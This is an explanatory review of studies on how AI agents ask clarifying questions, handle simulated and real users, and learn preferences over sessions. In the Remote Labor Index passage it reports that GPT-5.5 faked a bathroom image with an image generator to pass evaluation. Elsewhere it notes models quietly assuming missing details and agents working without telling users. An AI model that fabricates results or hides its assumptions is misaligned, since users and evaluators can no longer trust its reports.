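*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measures what clarifying questions contribute on 341 tasks that involve building games, small apps and websites. Each task has a document that lists 193 requirements on average, but the model sees only a request of about 13 tokens (words or parts of words). It can question a simulated user, who has the full document, for up to 20 rounds. It then writes its own requirements document.

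The researchers had OpenAI's coding agent Codex build the software from three inputs. The scoring differs between the rows of this table, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Software | Short request | Document written without questions | Document written after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

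Questions helped on all three kinds of software, but so did writing a document without asking any. Such a document contains nothing new from the user, yet it led to much better software than the short request did. Writing it accounts for 64% of the total gain on games, 29% on websites and 19% on small apps. Someone who compared only the first and last columns would credit the whole gain to the questions.

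Chen and colleagues didn't have Codex build the software from the original full document, so the software's scores don't show how far asking questions made up for a vague request. The scores for the models' documents give some idea. Each requirement counts +1 if the document covers it, 0 if the document omits it and −1 if the document contradicts it. Asking questions raised the average across six models from 0.212 to 0.494, still far from the maximum of 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 0.727.

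GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best documents even though only 20% of its questions clarified a requirement, the lowest share of the six models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share, 33%, but its documents scored 0.357. Something similar happened when models ran inside coding agents. Codex asked more productive questions than GPT-5.6 Sol on its own, but when the user gave precise answers, its documents scored 24% lower.

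A model therefore also has to make good use of the answers. Huang and colleagues tested this skill on its own with 20 questions, a game in which a player identifies a hidden object by asking yes-or-no questions. They gave several models the same finished list of questions and answers, and some were much better than others at naming the object.

### Three questions or ten before writing a specification

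An agent can also get useful answers but fail to use them properly in the finished product. Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Eliciting Specifications* with 189 small programming tasks. In each task, a model had to turn an informal description into a specification in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical statements. The specification has a precondition, which states what inputs the program accepts, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of its output. A specification counted as correct only if both parts compiled and passed tests of whether they allowed the right behaviour and ruled out the wrong kind.

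The experiment used three roles:

1. A questioner reads the description and asks a simulated developer about details it leaves open.
2. The simulated developer answers in plain language. It can see the correct specification, but it isn't allowed to write Lean code or copy the specification word for word.
3. A formaliser receives the questioner's improved description and writes the Lean.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the questioner and the developer throughout, while the formaliser varied. In the comparison condition, the same formaliser worked directly from the original description. The questioner could stop early, and on average it asked about 2.6 questions when the limit was three and about 7 when the limit was ten.

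| Formaliser | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% (5 fewer tasks) | 56.1% (8 fewer) |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% (12 more tasks) | 65.6% (12 more) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% (9 more tasks) | 64.6% (9 more) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% (1 more task) | 60.3% (6 fewer) |

The best result was 65.6%, up 6.3 percentage points, from GPT-5.6 with a limit of three questions. It solved 24 tasks that it had failed without asking any, but failed 12 that it had solved. If questions made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 6.5% of the time. None of the eight comparisons passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the gains are tentative evidence that questions help, and the losses could easily be due to chance.

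The questions also helped little. With GPT-5.6 as the formaliser, the questioner asked about 490 questions under the limit of three, or roughly 41 for each additional success. Raising the limit to ten added about 800 questions but no overall gain, because successes rose by four on advanced tasks and fell by four on basic ones.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did everything itself, the number of specifications that compiled fell from 162 without questions to 147 with a limit of three questions and 145 with a limit of ten. Most of the drop was due to the postconditions. Among the specifications that compiled, the share that were correct rose slightly, from 70% without questions to 74% with a limit of three and 73% with a limit of ten. A plausible explanation is that the answers contained useful information, but the richer descriptions led the model to write Lean that it couldn't get right.

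Claude Sonnet 5 only formalised, and it also lost six tasks with the higher limit. Each pairing of models had its own conversations, so the formalisers didn't all work from the same descriptions. For both reasons, the results don't show that one model shouldn't both ask and formalise.

One of the tasks was to specify a program that finds the longest common prefix of two lists of characters. For "flower" and "flow", this is "flow". The questioner could ask ten questions but stopped after three:

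1. It asked whether the inputs had to meet any conditions. The developer said that they didn't.
2. It asked how to define "longest". The developer said that no longer string should be a common prefix of both inputs.
3. It asked how many separate conditions the postcondition should have, and what they were. The developer listed five. The result is no longer than the first list and matches that list's opening characters. The same two conditions hold for the second list. Finally, the result stops only where one of the lists ends or their next characters differ.

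The resulting postcondition passed all 16 checks. The one written without questions had passed ten, and the checker couldn't decide the other six. That version required the result to be a prefix of both lists and at least as long as any other common prefix. This is a valid definition, so the questions had only led to a form that the checker could handle.

On a different task, a question corrected a real error. The program had to average two whole numbers, a and b, and GPT-5.6 first wrote this condition for the result r:

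a + b − 1 ≤ 2r ≤ a + b + 1.

If a is 1 and b is 0, this allows r to be 1, because 2 lies between 0 and 2, but the intended program rounds down and returns 0. The questioner asked whether the postcondition should use a range or an exact division, and the developer chose exact division. GPT-5.6 then wrote r = (a + b)/2 with whole-number division, which rules out the wrong result.

### How many questions models ask, and when they stop

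Models usually notice that information is missing, but they underestimate how much. On the logic problems in Huang and colleagues' study, models judged fewer than 1% of the incomplete problems to be complete. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model named exactly the facts it needed more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% of the time when three were.

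A poor first question did surprisingly little harm. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations that ended with enough information was at most five percentage points lower when the second question, but not the first, asked about a needed fact than when the first did. Giving up too early was a bigger problem. In the medical problems, the order of questions also mattered, because one finding determines what to examine next. Models that asked in the wrong order gave fewer correct answers even when they had collected every necessary fact.

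Models can also ask for too long, and the benchmark in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lowers their scores when they do. A model gets a question with several possible meanings and has up to five turns to find out which one the user has in mind. It earns one point for the right meaning, and the benchmark deducts from its score for the text it writes and for unhelpful questions.

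| Model | Average questioning turns | Right meaning | Score after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 | 0.002 | 39% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.2 | 79% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.4 | 84% | 0.66 |
| K2-Think V2 | 4.1 | 74% | −4.24 |

The model that almost never asked did far worse than the two that asked about once, and the one that asked about four times did no better than those two. These models differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't show what would happen if one of them asked more or less. But the pattern fits the tasks, where one good question can often separate the possible meanings.

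Ta and colleagues also compare each model with a planning program that is given the possible meanings and what distinguishes them. A model's "regret" is how far its score falls below the planner's. Suppose the planner scores 0.95 on a question and the best immediate answer scores 0.35, so asking good questions can add 0.60. A model that scores 0.65 falls short of the planner by 0.30, half of that possible gain, so its normalised regret is 0.5. A value of 1 means the model did no better than the best immediate answer.

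The lowest normalised regret in the main comparison was 0.56, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a separate test, three models had to find out which product a shopper wanted. Their normalised regret was 0.99, 1.07 and 2.01, so after the benchmark's penalty for conversation, asking questions had no real advantage over answering immediately. The penalty depends on how much the model writes, not on the user's time, so a short question that takes the user ten minutes to answer adds almost nothing to it.

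A model can also fill a gap without mentioning it. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,142 requests for help with computational science, each with up to ten missing or contradictory details. The models could ask one question per turn for up to 11 turns. GPT-5.2 did best on missing details, settling all of them through conversation in 52.7% of cases. (The paper's abstract gives that figure for fluid mechanics alone, but its discussion gives 29.8% as the best result in fluid mechanics.) Models did worst on choices about numerical methods, getting only about 10 to 21% of the missing details right.

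In other cases the final request was correct, but the model had not raised all the problems with the user. This happened in 8.2% of cases with missing details and 14.7% of those with contradictions, averaged over the five models. On contradictory requests about partial differential equations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 31.5% right but did not clarify all the problems in any of them. A correct silent guess saves the user some effort, but she can't check an assumption she doesn't know about, and in a simulation a wrong one can produce results that look plausible.

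In the main tests, Somasekharan and colleagues explicitly told the models to look for gaps and ask about them. Results like these show what models do when they are invited to ask questions, but give little evidence of how often agents ask in everyday use.

### Precise, vague and changeable users

Chen and colleagues based three simulated users on real conversations between developers and coding agents. One gives precise and stable answers, one stays vague, and one keeps changing the requirements.

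| Simulated user | Typical rounds with GPT-5.6 Sol | Average document score, six models |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | 2 to 3 | 0.609 |
| Changes requirements | about 6 | 0.439 |
| Vague | 14 to 15 | 0.433 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the vague user went through about five times as many rounds as the precise user and still got a worse document. Gemini 3.1 Pro barely adapted, stopping after two or three rounds with every user. Much of the changeable user's new information appeared only after several rounds, so an agent that asked everything at the start would have missed it.

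The number of rounds is only a rough measure of guidance here. Each question GPT-5.6 Sol asked the precise user clarified 1.4 requirements on average, and a typical document has 193, so the model must have asked many questions per round or guessed a large share of the requirements correctly.

A difficult user mattered less in Ta and colleagues' benchmark. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 1.6 questioning turns with a cooperative user, 2.0 with a vague one and 2.5 with one who contradicted herself, but it found the right meaning about 77% of the time with all three. Qwen 3.5 Flash needed about twice as many turns with the difficult users, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. A few extra turns can make up for unclear answers when the agent only has to pick one of several meanings, but that is much harder when it needs dozens of details.

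### Simulated users who already know the answer

In most of these conversations, a language model plays the user and can see the correct answer, which probably makes questions look more useful than they are. When the questioner asked how many conditions the postcondition for the common prefix should have, the simulated developer could list all five because it had the reference specification. A real developer might never have thought about it, or might misunderstand the question.

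The simulated answers also match the scoring unusually well, because the reference that the simulated user reads often determines which result counts as correct. A question can therefore reveal what the benchmark rewards as well as what a person would want. For example, the later version of the common-prefix specification passed extra checks, although the first version had no demonstrated error.

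Some simulated users are set up in ways that make asking questions less useful. Allaham and colleagues told their simulated developer to answer only the question asked, in at most three sentences. Somasekharan and colleagues' simulated user told the model to make a reasonable assumption when a detail was missing from the reference. A real person can volunteer something important or notice that the agent has misunderstood them. These benchmarks leave out some of the benefits of talking to people, as well as many of the difficulties.

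Somasekharan and colleagues ran 80 cases with three different models playing the user to check whether the choice of model mattered. The share of cases that the assistant settled through conversation stayed between 42.5% and 46.2%. But all three models had access to the hidden reference, so their agreement doesn't show that people would give similar answers. Chen and colleagues had two people read conversations and identify which of the three characters was speaking, which they did correctly 95.8% of the time. This confirms that the characters are distinct, but it doesn't show that they are realistic, because caricatures would pass the same test.

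None of these clarification benchmarks reports a direct comparison with real users answering the questions on the same tasks. Ta et al. and Allaham et al. both leave tests with people to future work. Studies of people directing agents provide some evidence from real users, but on different tasks.

The Remote Labor Index shows that machine stand-ins for people can be inaccurate. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators and adjusted it until it accepted about as much of the older agents' work as people did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one of those projects, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and catching this required opening the 3D model. The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so stand-ins may be good enough for comparing agents even when their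 estimates of an effect's size are badly wrong.

Allaham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test to run before bringing in real developers. Researchers could hide parts of the reference from the simulated user, make some of its answers uncertain or inconsistent, and measure how quickly the benefit of asking clarifying questions disappears.

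## Studies of people directing agents

Real users don't have a reference answer to work from. They know things about the task that they don't think to mention, and they discover some of what they want only when they see what the agent has made. Experiments with people can also measure how much time guidance takes and whether users mind giving it.

### Developers fixing issues in code they knew

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers try to resolve 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in public codebases they had worked on before. The developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most sessions lasted about an hour. An issue counted as resolved if the developer was satisfied enough with the fix to submit it, or had only some setup or testing left before submitting it.

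The developers resolved 16 of 29 issues, not counting four that they dropped for outside reasons. Some gave the agent the whole issue description and asked it to solve everything. Others split the issue into parts and moved on to the next part only when they were happy with the previous one.

| What the developer did | Resolved when they did this | Resolved when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Split the issue into steps instead of handing it all over | 83% | 38% |
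| Gave the agent expert knowledge of the code | 64% | 29% |
| Wrote some of the code by hand | 79% | 33% |
| Debugged or tested by hand | 53% | 60% |

Working in steps took an average of 11.0 prompts per issue, compared with 7.0 for handing over the whole issue. But working in steps succeeded much more often, so it took fewer prompts per resolved issue, roughly 13 compared with 18. Resolved issues took 10.3 prompts on average and unresolved ones 7.1.

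These results don't establish that working in steps caused the success, because the developers chose their own strategy. One developer who had used Cursor before handed over self-contained issues and guided the agent more closely on issues that involved several parts of the code. If others did the same, the issues they tackled in steps were harder, and the table understates the benefit. On the other hand, developers who worked in steps read the existing code on 15 of their 18 issues, compared with 9 of 15 for the rest, so they may have succeeded because they understood the problem better.

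The number of prompts could be a result of success as well as a cause. A developer who is making progress has a reason to keep prompting, while one who is stuck may give up. Prompt counts and success also varied with the kind of issue. Feature requests took 11.2 prompts on average and bugs took 6.3. The developers fixed all 5 bugs that concerned only the user interface, but 5 of the 13 other bugs.

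The samples are also small. The percentages for the two strategies are consistent with ten successes in 12 issues and six in 16, so two more failures among the 12 would have lowered 83% to 67%. Several issues came from the same developer, and all the participants worked for one company that promotes AI tools. Kumar and colleagues report no significance tests and warn against generalising.

The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is also old. Current agents can finish many jobs from a single prompt that it could not, so the 38% is a poor guide to how often handing over a whole issue works now. The advantage of working in steps may still hold. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), newer models completed 40.3% of tasks from a full specification, 51.6% when the requests came in steps, and 64.1% when they also received corrections.

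### What the first prompt lacked

Kumar and colleagues separated two kinds of information in the developers' prompts. The first was information the agent could have found in the issue description or the test logs. The second was expert knowledge of the project's conventions. For example, one developer told the agent, "Usually we don't set an upperbound", apparently about version numbers.

Developers included expert knowledge in 49% of the prompts that asked for a new change and 65% of those that asked the agent to revise one. They had this knowledge before they started, but often supplied it only after seeing an unsatisfactory attempt. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it is hard to foresee which knowledge will matter, and tedious to write it all down. The developers therefore saved effort by waiting, as the trip-booking agent does when it asks about a detail only once it matters.

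However, they also wrote code by hand on 14 issues, mostly by editing the agent's code, so those fixes were partly due to their own programming rather than their guidance.

The developers also spent more time on the agent than a count of their prompts would show. Cursor lets people do other work while the agent runs, but the developers watched it after 84% of prompts. One who edited code while the agent ran found that it had duplicated part of the fix. Another waited for it to finish so that the changes would stay easy to follow.

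### Answering questions before the work starts

A system can ask in advance for information that the user knows but left out of the first prompt. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) presents PAWNI, a system that questions the user and then writes a long, structured prompt to paste into an ordinary chatbot. Four people each did one large task, such as planning a 30-day trip around Europe or a 16-week course on quantum computing, first with a chatbot alone and then, after a day's break, with PAWNI.

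With PAWNI, the average number of turns with the chatbot fell from 6.25 to 1, and the number spent on corrections fell from 2.75 to none. But before that turn, PAWNI presented an average of 36 questions in about four rounds, which took 37.5 minutes. Using the chatbot took another 9 minutes, so the whole task took 46.5 minutes, compared with 44.0 without PAWNI.

Turns with the main model fell by 84%, but this overstates the reduction in guidance. People spent slightly more time on the task, and most of their effort had moved to an earlier stage. One participant who had needed five corrections with the chatbot alone went through three rounds of questions instead.

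The average times were similar only because of one participant. Three participants took 7, 11 and 19 minutes longer with PAWNI, while the one planning a trip saved 27 minutes. That participant's task also changed, because PAWNI pointed out that the budget wouldn't cover two travellers, so the second plan was for one. This makes the times harder to compare, but it also illustrates a benefit of asking early, since the user learned of the problem before the chatbot had written a plan.

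Participants rated the results with PAWNI 6.50 out of 7 on average, up from 4.04, and their reported workload fell from 39.6 to 21.7 out of 100. These gains are weak evidence because everyone used PAWNI on the second day, when practice from the first day should have helped them. Sankar and colleagues argue the opposite, that this order made the test harder for their system.

### Questions compared with a written description

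Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* by giving all 388 participants the same five-minute limit. Each person told GPT-4 what they thought about one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some wrote a paragraph, while others answered GPT-4's questions, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or about examples it made up. On the article task, two more groups labelled existing articles.

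Participants then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 predicted their judgments from what they had told it, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to their actual judgments.

Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs on all three subjects, although the result on stealing bread is uncertain because the study had too few participants. Across all the types of question, questions led to better predictions than paragraphs in six or seven of ten comparisons, depending on the measure. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so.

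The advantage arose partly because people overestimated how much their paragraphs covered. Those who wrote about articles rated their coverage 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. Among those who wrote about stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". GPT-4's predictions about email addresses were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information, though this may be noise.

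Answering questions could also have changed what people wanted. Li and colleagues compared the judgments of people who had answered questions with those of people who had written paragraphs, and found no sign that it had.

Both groups had a five-minute limit, but writers could submit early while the chatbot kept asking questions until time ran out, so some of the chatbot's advantage may have come from keeping people at the task. The chatbot also asked all its questions before GPT-4 made any predictions, and nobody corrected GPT-4 afterwards. The study therefore shows that questions can improve the guidance people give at the start, but it doesn't test whether guidance during the work is better still.

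### Writing a more complete specification

A good form can partly replace questions. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 72 people who had studied writing software requirements. Each used the free version of ChatGPT to write a Python program that either suggested meeting times or checked whether limited resources could meet a set of requests. The task description was short and left many details open.

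One group started programming straight away. Another first filled in a form with six headings, including the goal, the inputs and outputs, and any constraints. A third group's form had nine headings and also covered what must always be true, what the program must never do, how it should handle unusual cases and how it should choose between equally valid results.

The researchers ran each program against 33 hidden tests. Compared with no form, the shorter form reduced failures by 8.7% and the longer one by 47.2%. All three groups could exchange unlimited messages with ChatGPT while programming, so conversation alone didn't make up for a specification that lacked detail. Participants who hadn't spelled out these details may not have known that anything was missing, since they overestimated how correct their programs were by about 23 percentage points.

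The size of the improvement partly reflects the design of the tests. Onagh and Nayebi sorted the tests by type of failure, and several types, such as unusual cases and ties, matched headings on the longer form. The form therefore pointed people towards what the tests would check. The tests also followed the researchers' idea of sensible rules, so a program could fail a test even if it broke ties the way the participant wanted.

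After the first version, everyone received a new requirement, such as not starting meetings after 15:00 on Fridays. More of the third group's programs then failed a test they had previously passed, although each affected program lost less of its correct behaviour. A detailed specification at the start reduced the need for correction but didn't remove it.

### Working alongside the agent

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) studied people who could step in at any time. Each person shared a workspace with a GPT-4o agent, and either could edit the document or send a message without waiting for the other. The study included 99 people and 150 sessions, 50 for each of three tasks. Users compared the joint result with what an agent working alone had produced from the opening request.

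| Task | Preferred the joint result | Satisfaction with the process, out of 5 | Share of users' actions that were direct work on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 86% | 3.78 | 24% |
| Analysing a table of data | 74% | 4.06 | 21% |
| Writing the part of a paper that reviews earlier research | 66% | 3.06 | 32% |

Users were happiest with the data analysis, where the agent wrote and ran most of the code while they thought of new questions to ask. They were least happy with the research review, where many were experts with firm views on how to organise the papers and often had to direct the agent step by step. Interaction can tire users even when it improves the result.

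The win rates show that the opening requests left out a lot, but they don't show that continual interaction beats a thorough brief. The agent working alone got only the opening request, and the study didn't test it with a longer one. Users also did some of the work themselves, and they may have favoured documents they had helped write.

Communication broke down in 65% of the sessions, for example when agents worked without telling the user what they were doing or gave poor summaries afterwards. In 40% of the sessions, agents lost track of the situation, sometimes repeating a question or ignoring the user's earlier feedback.

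In another test, professional travel planners and data analysts used an agent both freely and by strictly taking turns with it. They preferred the free version 70% of the time on both tasks. Their satisfaction was also higher with it, at 3.95 against 3.55 for travel planning and 4.25 against 3.55 for data analysis. With only 20 trials per task, the exact figures are uncertain, but both versions used the same agent, so differences in its ability can't explain the preference.

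### When questions become a burden

An agent can also ask too much. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had 201 people write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three randomly assigned assistants. The first was an ordinary eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and the second was the same model with instructions to ask follow-up and clarifying questions. The third, CollabLLM, had learned when questions and suggestions help later in a conversation. During training, a simulated user continued the conversation after each possible reply, and the system rewarded replies that led to a good final result without giving the user too much to read.

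People rated CollabLLM's documents 8.50 out of 10 on average. They were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the ordinary model and spent 10.4% less time. They spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the model instructed to ask questions. The two time figures imply that people took about 6% longer with the instructed model than with the ordinary one, so asking more questions doesn't in itself save time.

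One user complained that the assistant with those instructions "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM drew a similar complaint about having to repeat information. But users also disliked an assistant that asked too little, and one said the ordinary model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Participants all had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether some would have been satisfied after one turn.

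Training a model to ask more questions can also make it ask unnecessary ones. In a separate test of question answering, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the ordinary model, and on 28% of clear questions, compared with 10%.

People easily ignore questions that are too general. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the Cursor agent ended 62% of its responses by suggesting what to do next, and developers took up only 7% of these suggestions. The ones they answered tended to be more specific, such as an offer to show how to remove a particular piece of tracking code.

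The number of questions seems to matter less than whether they are worth answering. PAWNI's four users faced dozens of questions but reported a lower workload than with the chatbot alone. They rated the waiting time worst of any part of the process, at 3.5 out of 7.

The robot-teaching studies by Hejna and Sadigh and by Myers and colleagues had consistent findings. People struggled with clips they couldn't tell apart and preferred an agent that asked only when the answer mattered. Neither study shows how many questions people will tolerate.

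Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or renting a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two multiple-choice questions, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. These people were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reviewing the answers and asked for fewer changes. But they accepted more answers that broke a stated requirement, so some of that reduction came from checking less carefully.

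## Studies that follow one user across many tasks

In most of the experiments so far, the agent starts each task with no information about its user. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that developers still build and test coding agents on isolated tasks, which does not reward the agents for learning from earlier sessions. If guidance on one task also helped with later ones, even a long series of corrections could be worth the user's effort.

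### How an agent carries a preference forward

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a writing assistant that learns from the changes people make to its drafts. The user doesn't have to rate or compare anything, because she would edit the drafts before using them anyway. The agent works in a loop:

1. It drafts an email or a summary, and the user edits the draft.
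2. If she changed a lot, a language model infers a preference that would explain the changes, such as "brief, with bullet points". If she changed little, the agent keeps the preference it used for the draft.
3. It stores the preference together with a numerical description of the document.
4. For the next document, it looks up the most similar earlier ones, combines their preferences into one instruction, and writes a new draft. The user's next edit then confirms or revises the preference.

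An agent can store what it learns from answers and comparisons in the same way. The language model doesn't change, so the agent only needs to keep a list of short notes for each user. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) goes further and trains the model on the edits.

The email agent can illustrate this loop, using invented numbers. In week one it has no notes, and the business owner makes 20 corrections. One moves a payment alert from her bank to "answer today", and the agent notes that messages from the bank are urgent. In week two she makes seven corrections. Four concern new kinds of message, and three concern the bank's newsletter, which the agent treated as urgent because its note was too broad. The agent then narrows the note to payment alerts.

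In week three she hires a bookkeeper, so supplier invoices now belong in "receipts" instead of "answer today". If the agent rewrites its note after the first misfiled invoice, she corrects only that one. If it keeps the old note, she corrects all eight invoices that arrive that week. She also makes three corrections to other messages, so her total for the week is either 4 or 11.

### How quickly edits and corrections fall

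Gao and colleagues tested their assistant across 200 documents, with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user's preferences varied with the kind of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news articles. The assistant wasn't told which kind it had received. The researchers measured editing effort by counting the tokens the user added, deleted or replaced. The table gives the average per document, using the best version of their method for each task.

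| What the agent used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier documents | 241 | 156 |
| One preference, inferred from early edits and then frozen | 326 | 123 |
| One preference, updated after every edit | 290 | 134 |
| Preferences from similar documents | 165 | 42 |
| The true preference, supplied outright | 33 | 9 |

Remembering preferences from similar documents reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Using a single preference for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning, and continuing to update that preference did not consistently help. The benefit therefore came mainly from matching preferences to the right documents, and much less from learning for longer.

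Editing per document fell after the early rounds, but the share of drafts that the user left untouched rose only slightly. Much of the reduction came from smaller edits. The agent's notes already mentioned bullet points for Wikipedia pages in round 19. A sample from round 12 still missed the question-and-answer format that the user wanted for film reviews, but a sample from round 123 included it.

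In a check with real people, three participants edited drafts to fit preferences the researchers had assigned. They left 60% of the learning agent's drafts untouched, compared with 76.7% of the drafts written from the true preference. This supports the ranking from the simulation, but it doesn't show how a real person's editing would change over 200 documents.

In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) counted corrections instead of edits. Each of their 100 simulated users worked with an agent on 20 problems in each of five subjects, one problem per session. Every user had three preferences about how the agent should communicate, such as putting the key points at the end, and corrected the agent when it ignored one. After each session, the agent wrote notes on what it had learned.

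With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the notes reduced corrections from an average of 2.98 per session to 1.96. The advantage over an agent without notes grew fastest in the first five sessions and levelled off towards the last ten. The user still had to correct the agent about twice per session, so an agent can have a preference in its notes and fail to follow it. The notes barely helped a smaller Qwen model at first, reducing corrections from 2.67 to 2.62. After the researchers trained it to write better notes, the average fell to 2.01.

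Mehri and colleagues also studied 19 real people over three sessions. The participants adopted preferences for the study and used agents with and without memory.

| Median turns per session | First session | Third session |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with memory | 8 | 6 |
| Coding, without memory | 8 | 10 |
| Mixed tasks, with memory | 6 | 4 |
| Mixed tasks, without memory | 8 | 8 |

The results point in the same direction as the simulations, although there were only three sessions and people may behave differently when the preferences are their own. Participants found that memory helped less when the tasks varied, and that relying on remembered preferences worked less well than restating them.

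*TellOnce* (2026) tries to make corrections to coding agents and similar assistants carry over more reliably by turning each one into a rule that specifies when it applies. For example, a user might tell the agent once to delete temporary files before it finishes. Agents with these rules violated fewer of the user's preferences on later tasks, without further corrections.

### Learning a new user from a few comparisons

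An agent can learn about a new user much faster if it already knows how people's preferences tend to vary. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, present a method called PReF that first learns a small set of scoring functions from many users' comparisons. It assumes that each person's score for a reply is a weighted sum of these functions:

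r = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + … + λ_Jφ_J.

Each φ measures one property of the reply, and each λ is the weight this user gives it. Suppose one function measures brevity and another formality, and a user's weights are 2 and −1. A reply that scores 1 on both is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to her, and one that scores 0 on both is worth 0. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 73% chance that she prefers the brief, formal reply.

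For a new user, PReF only has to estimate the weights, and using more than about six functions added little accuracy. PReF asks the user about the pairs of replies for which the remaining plausible weights give the most conflicting predictions. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

The researchers then tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons so that the system could learn their preferences, then 15 more to evaluate it. They preferred the personalised replies to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

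Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, trained a small Llama model to predict a user's next choice between two responses from a few earlier choices. On a test of writing reviews for simulated users, the personalised model beat the original 78.4% of the time after four choices and 80.4% after eight. Most of the gain therefore came from the first four, although four choices can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user and eight can distinguish at most 256.

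Simulated users preferred the FSPO model's answers to everyday questions over the original model's in 82.6% of comparisons. Among 50 real people, the FSPO model won 68% of comparisons with the original model and 72% with a version fine-tuned on the same kind of data without personalisation. Some of the gain over the original model may reflect generally better answers, because a model given ordinary preference training, apparently with no information about the individual user, also beat the original in 72.4% of simulated comparisons.

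These small numbers exclude the guidance used to train the systems, much as the few-label robot results excluded the labels for earlier tasks. FSPO used over a million comparisons, all from simulated users, and the scoring functions in the PReF volunteer study also came from simulated users. A new person benefits only if the training covered people with similar preferences.

### Written profiles

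A user could instead write down her preferences at the start. Shenfeld and colleagues compared this approach with PReF, using instructions that real participants in an earlier project had written for a chatbot.

| What the system knew about the user | Win rate over ordinary replies |
|---|---|
| Her written instructions | 61.9% |
| Five comparisons | 76.7% |
| Ten comparisons | 80.2% |

Five comparisons were more useful than a written profile, which fits the earlier finding that people describe their preferences less completely than they think. But language models judged the replies on the participants' behalf, without the participants ever seeing them, and also supplied many of the training comparisons, which probably favoured PReF. PReF also steers replies directly towards a high predicted score, while written instructions work only if the model follows them. The researchers didn't compare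 how long the instructions and the comparisons took.

The result favours a short set of choices over a written description. It doesn't show that continual interaction is better than either, because both kinds of guidance came before the system started work.

A complete and accurate profile is much harder to beat. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, the original model had a win rate of 90.9% when it was given the full description of each user. Their best version of FSPO, which first wrote its own description from the user's comparisons, reached 90.3%. However, the full descriptions were unusually good because a language model had expanded them until they settled the choices the simulated users had to make. A real person writing such a description would have to foresee those choices.

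*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap between learning preferences and being told them. Its benchmark follows four simulated users, based on television characters, through 99 sessions over four simulated months. It covers 14 preferences about how an agent should behave, such as whether it should ask before acting. A user's preferences can differ between work and personal life, and users reveal them only by reacting to what the agent does.

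After the four months, agents without memory chose the user's preferred behaviour 49.6% of the time, and agents with the best memory system did so 59.2% of the time. When the researchers told them the relevant preference, the agents chose correctly 99% of the time. The best system kept a file of notes that the agent read in full. Three other systems searched their records for messages similar to the current one, and agents using them did no better than agents without memory.

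Searching failed because similar messages often didn't contain the relevant preference. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the agent sent without being asked. All the memory systems had stored the objection, but when the agent next had to decide whether to send a reminder, the search returned other events instead.

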